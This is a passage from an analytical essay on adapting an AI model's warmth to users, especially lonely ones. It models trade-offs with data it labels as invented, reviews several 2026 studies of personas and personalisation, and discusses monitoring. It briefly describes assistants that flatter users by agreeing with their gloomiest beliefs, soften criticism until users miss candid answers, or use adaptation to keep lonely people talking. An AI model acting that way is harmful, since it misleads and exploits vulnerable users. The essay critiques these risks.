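If the worst-affected group sets the default, everybody gets the neutral style. Nobody does worse than the baseline, but the other 80% of users miss a 3-point gain. The developer also has to know which group is worst affected, and the smallest groups often show the worst results by chance.

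Letting users choose relies on them knowing how a month of warmth will affect them. If they all chose correctly, the average gain would be 2.4 points. But people may prefer a style that harms them. Stressed adolescents, for example, tended to prefer the relational chatbot. Suppose 70% of lonely users and half of the others choose warmth, and it affects them as it did in the trial. Lonely users would then lose 4.9 points on average and the others would gain 1.5, so the average gain across all users would be only 0.22.

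With automatic adaptation, software flags users who seem lonely and gives them the neutral style. If it detects a share s of lonely users and wrongly flags a share f of the others,

average effect = 0.8 × 3 × (1 − f) − 0.2 × 7 × (1 − s).

Perfect targeting (s = 1, f = 0) gives +2.4. A classifier that detects 70% of lonely users and wrongly flags 10% of the others gives 2.16 − 0.42 = +1.74.

| Invented data: change from neutral for all | Lonely users | Other users | Everyone |
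|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral for all | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Warm for all | −7 | +3 | +1.0 |
| User choice, as above | −4.9 | +1.5 | +0.22 |
| Classifier | −2.1 | +2.7 | +1.74 |
| Perfect targeting | 0 | +3 | +2.4 |

The classifier achieves almost three quarters of the possible gain, but lonely users still lose an average of 2.1 points. All of that loss falls on the 60 lonely people in every 1,000 users whom it fails to flag. They stay with the warm assistant and lose an average of 7 points. The classifier also flags 80 people who aren't lonely, more than a third of everyone it flags, and they miss a 3-point gain. A model of conditional effects, such as a causal forest, could choose the style without detecting loneliness first, but it would still give some people the wrong one.

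### When harm counts for more

These averages count a point lost by a lonely user the same as a point gained by another user. A developer might reasonably give the lonely user's loss more weight, because lonely users start 10 points lower and may have less help if things go wrong. If w is the number of points other users must gain to make up for one point lost by a lonely user, the score is 2.4 − 1.4w for the warm default, 2.16 − 0.42w for the classifier, and 0 for the neutral default.

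| Invented data: weighted score | w = 1 | w = 3 | w = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral for all | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Warm for all | +1.0 | −1.8 | −6.0 |
| Classifier | +1.74 | +0.90 | −0.36 |

The warm default does worse than the neutral one when w exceeds about 1.7, and the classifier does worse than the neutral default when w exceeds about 5.1. The right value of w is a judgement about fairness, so no trial can measure it. The developer should write down the value before seeing the results, so that nobody can choose one afterwards to justify a favourite product.

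The weight also affects how readily the classifier should flag people. A more sensitive setting might detect 90% of lonely users but wrongly flag 30% of the others. Its unweighted average is lower, at +1.54, but with w = 3 it scores +1.26, compared with +0.90 for the original setting.

### A relational default in a real product

The largest test of a warm default comes from Agnes AI, a Singapore-based chatbot platform. In *AI Persona, Service Consumption, and User Intent Entropy*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) randomly gave 9,586 new users one of two system prompts for 18 days in December 2025, using the same model for both. The relational persona was warmer, more empathetic and more engaging, while the other was concise, neutral and task-focused.

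Users with the relational persona had 8.1% more sessions and 24.2% more chat rounds (a user's message plus the replies to it), and created 12.3% more files. The researchers also sorted users by the purpose of their first message, written before they saw any reply.

| Effect of the relational persona in the first session | Wanted a task done | Wanted to socialise | Wanted information |
|---|---|---|---|
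| Number of users | 3,960 | 3,248 | 1,884 |
| Chat rounds | +0.7% | +16.0% | +15.9% |
| Session length | +6.5% | +10.8% | +17.2% |
| Files created | +2.5% | +2.8% | +18.7% |

None of the effects on people who wanted a task done was statistically significant. People who came for information talked more and produced more, while those who came to socialise only talked more. Li and colleagues conclude that firms should consider matching the persona to the user's purpose.

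The differences between the groups are less certain than the paper reports. Its Poisson regressions use standard errors that assume the variance of a count equals its mean, but among people who came to socialise, the mean number of chat rounds was 6.0 and the variance was about 169 (a standard deviation of 13.0). I roughly recalculated the results from the published standard deviations. Comparing the effect on chat rounds in the task group with the effect in each of the other two groups gave p-values of about 0.1, and the rise in files among people who wanted information would no longer be significant. The groups did not differ significantly in session length, which the researchers analysed with a different method. The overall increase in chat rounds is better supported, since a simpler check also found it (2.3 more rounds per user, with a standard error of 0.84).

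The number of later sessions that opened with social conversation rose by 49.4%, compared with 12.2% for those that opened with a task. The researchers classified each later session by its own first message, so these figures compare kinds of session rather than kinds of user. The larger rise in social sessions suggests that a relational persona leads people to come back for company more often.

The experiment didn't measure satisfaction or wellbeing. More conversation could mean that lonely users were getting support or becoming dependent, and a company that chose its default behaviour by usage would treat both as success. Even the files are weak evidence of benefit, since the platform's records don't show whether users got what they wanted.

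### Letting users adjust the personality

Jayasiriwardene, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *From Fixed to Flexible*, gave 60 people a GPT-4.1 chatbot with eight personality sliders. Participants discussed a stressful deadline, a nightmare and a difficult team project, spending six turns on each. They set all the sliders beforehand and could move one after each turn.

People wanted different personalities for different tasks, and they didn't all agree within a task. For the stressful deadline, 46.7% ended with a lively, engaged and helpful assistant, while 38.3% ended with one that was low on most traits but still helpful. A single user may therefore need to change the assistant's personality between tasks rather than choose it once.

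Average trust rose from 3.57 to 3.85 on a five-point scale after participants adjusted a chatbot's personality with eight five-point sliders. The sliders may not have caused the increase, because the first score measured trust in AI generally, the second measured trust in this chatbot, and nobody used a chatbot with a fixed personality for comparison. Fifteen participants reported that moving the sliders made little difference. Seven suggested preset personalities, which would be easier to use and easier for a developer to test than the sliders' 390,625 possible combinations.

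The study didn't measure whether the settings people chose were good for them. Participants often adjusted the slider that controlled the chatbot's subservience. In the team project task, one participant said the chatbot's harshness was affecting how they saw their ability to lead, and said they prioritised subservience, among other traits. The chatbot may have been needlessly rude, or its criticism may have been fair but unwelcome. A product can let users choose the assistant's tone without letting them choose whether it corrects mistakes.

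### Medium settings and similar personalities

In *Vibe Check*, Rahman and Desai (2026) had 150 people plan a day in New York with a GPT-4o assistant. The researchers set all of its Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and emotional stability) to low, medium or high, with 50 people at each level.

| | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, 1–7 | 5.30 | 5.79 | 5.52 |
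| Perceived intelligence, 1–5 | 3.88 | 4.31 | 3.82 |
| Finished every step in ten minutes | 44 of 50 | 41 of 50 | 45 of 50 |

The medium assistant got significantly better ratings than the low one on all six measures, but it beat the high one only on intelligence and likeability. Its users were not more likely to finish the task, and the differences in completion were small enough to be chance, so the study gives no evidence that the version people liked best also helped them most. The study also can't identify the best level of warmth, because it varied all five traits together.

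Rahman and Desai also tested whether people prefer an assistant that resembles them. They scored similarity as

similarity = 1 − √(Σ(Pᵢ − Cᵢ)²) / √80,

where Pᵢ is the user's score on trait i and Cᵢ is the assistant's, coded 1, 3 or 5. Similarity had correlations of 0.23 to 0.30 with the ratings. But most people score somewhere in the middle on several traits, so the medium assistant was the most similar to its users (a median of 0.72, against 0.30 for the low assistant and 0.54 for the high one). People may have liked it for being moderate. After the researchers accounted for the assistant's level, similarity explained only 0.9% to 2.5% more of the variation in the five ratings they report, and only the result for trust reached significance (p = 0.049). This is much weaker support for matching than the headline of Northeastern Global News' *People prefer to talk to chatbots that share similar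 personality traits* suggests.

### Assistants that know the user

To adapt to users, an assistant needs information about them, and having that information could itself change how people behave. In *Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind study, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned people to one of three assistants. One had no information about them, one had summaries of their earlier conversations, and one had a profile based on a long questionnaire. The analysis covers the 992 people who completed five daily conversations about relationships.

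Participants noticed the personalisation, but they grew to feel closer to the assistant at about the same rate in all three groups over the five days. At the end, when participants had to think of new uses for a household object, those with personalised assistants accepted no more of the AI's impossible suggestions than the others did.

After the first conversation, people with personalised assistants were less inclined to take the advice, by 0.35 standard deviations for the assistant with memory and 0.41 for the one with the profile. The memory assistant had no earlier conversations to draw on at that point, so the wording of its instructions may explain its result. In an exploratory analysis, the amount of personal information people disclosed grew faster with the memory assistant (p = 0.011), but they didn't describe their conversations as more intimate.

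These results suggest that personalisation doesn't always create attachment, at least within five days. They don't show that adaptation protects anyone. The assistants tailored their advice to what they knew about the user, but the study did not test whether lonely people are better off when an assistant adjusts its warmth for them.

### The dispute over adaptation

The main argument for adapting an assistant's personality is that no single default works for everyone. Adapting it can also make it better suited to the task. Rahman and Desai recommend starting with a medium personality and adjusting it based on the user's feedback and the system's own inferences.

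The same methods can be used to persuade users. Rahman and Desai describe matching an assistant's personality to the user as a "trust slider", and Desai told Northeastern Global News that the findings open "so much room for innovation as well as manipulation". A system that identifies lonely users to protect them can also be used to keep them talking. Rahman and Desai therefore want users to be able to see, change and override any adaptation, and suggest that assistants in fields like health and finance may need tighter limits on it.

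Privacy is another objection, because detecting loneliness means guessing about someone's mental health. Wrong guesses can also lead to stereotyping. A user flagged as lonely might get simpler explanations or constant suggestions to join a club, as well as a cooler tone. Akbulut and colleagues told their models to use only what participants had stated, and they cite earlier work in which models' inferences about users led to pigeonholing.

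Adaptation can be paternalistic too. The −7 is an average, so warmth may help some lonely users, and an adult who understands the risk may still want it. Adaptation's most serious drawback is that it can deprive users of candid answers. If an assistant softens its replies to a user who reacts badly to criticism, she may never hear that her plan is a bad one, and she can't know what it would have told someone else.

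The objections are strongest when an assistant infers things about users without telling them, or changes what it asserts. They are much weaker when it asks whether the user wants company or quick help, explains what the setting does, and changes only its tone. Asking will miss some people, but users know what they have disclosed and can change their answer.

A developer who still wants to use a classifier should test it by randomly assigning people to the adaptive policy or a fixed default. In the invented example, the classifier beats a warm style for everyone by only 0.74 points on average, and detecting that difference would take about 23,000 people. The advantage among lonely users is 4.9 points, so a trial with about 520 of them would have the usual 80% power to detect it.

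### Changing only what does harm

A developer should find out which part of the warm style causes the harm before sorting users into groups. The cause may be agreement rather than warmth, as in Cheng and colleagues' experiment. If lonely users in the hypothetical trial do worse because the warm assistant agrees with their gloomiest beliefs, the assistant could stay warm while plainly correcting those beliefs.

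Suppose this change reduces lonely users' loss from 7 points to 2 and leaves the other users' gain at 3. The average effect is then 0.2 × (−2) + 0.8 × 3 = +2.0, which is better than the classifier's +1.74 and doesn't require identifying lonely users. Any change that reduced the loss to less than 3.3 points would have a better average effect than the classifier, provided the other users kept their gain.

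One way to build such an assistant is to write the factual answer first, then add warm wording and check that the claims haven't changed. Any correction should come early and without extra hedging, so that a novice doesn't mistake politeness for doubt. Instructions alone may not be enough, since Ibrahim and colleagues found that prompting for warmth also increased errors.

If the harm comes from attachment, removing deference won't help, and the developer should instead try removing relationship-seeking while keeping ordinary friendliness. A trial that randomises these features separately could show which one causes the harm. If lonely users still lose several points with every warm version, the developer must again choose among the four policies.

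### Monitoring after release

To find out whether the chosen policy works, the developer needs a panel of users who agree to answer the loneliness questions before they start and a wellbeing questionnaire every month, because usage figures can't show this. A randomly chosen part of the panel should keep the neutral style. Otherwise, a drop in wellbeing over the winter could be mistaken for an effect of the assistant. The developer should report results separately for each group named in advance, and keep sending the questionnaire to people who stop using the assistant.

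The developer should decide in advance what result would reverse the policy. Suppose each month brings a new panel with 1,000 lonely users on each style, and the developer will withdraw warmth from lonely users if they score at least 2 points lower with it. The standard error of the difference is 0.9 points, so this rule would detect a true loss of 3 points about 87% of the time. If warmth did no harm, there would be a false alarm in about 1.3% of months, and about 14% of years would have at least one. Requiring a second bad month before acting would make false alarms rare, but it would expose users to any real harm for another month. For dangerous failures, such as encouraging a user in a suicidal crisis, a single confirmed case should be enough to withdraw the version responsible.

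A new model, system prompt or memory feature can change the effect of a style, so the developer should repeat the tests with each change. Before release, the developer should test both styles on prompts from simulated users in each group. After release, the developer should use a new panel to check the effects on people. Any classifier also needs retesting, because users may write differently to a new assistant, which may change the classifier's error rates.

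An assistant's average effect also depends on its mix of users. In the invented example, if a warm assistant attracts enough lonely people to make up more than 30% of its users, its average effect becomes negative even though the model hasn't changed.
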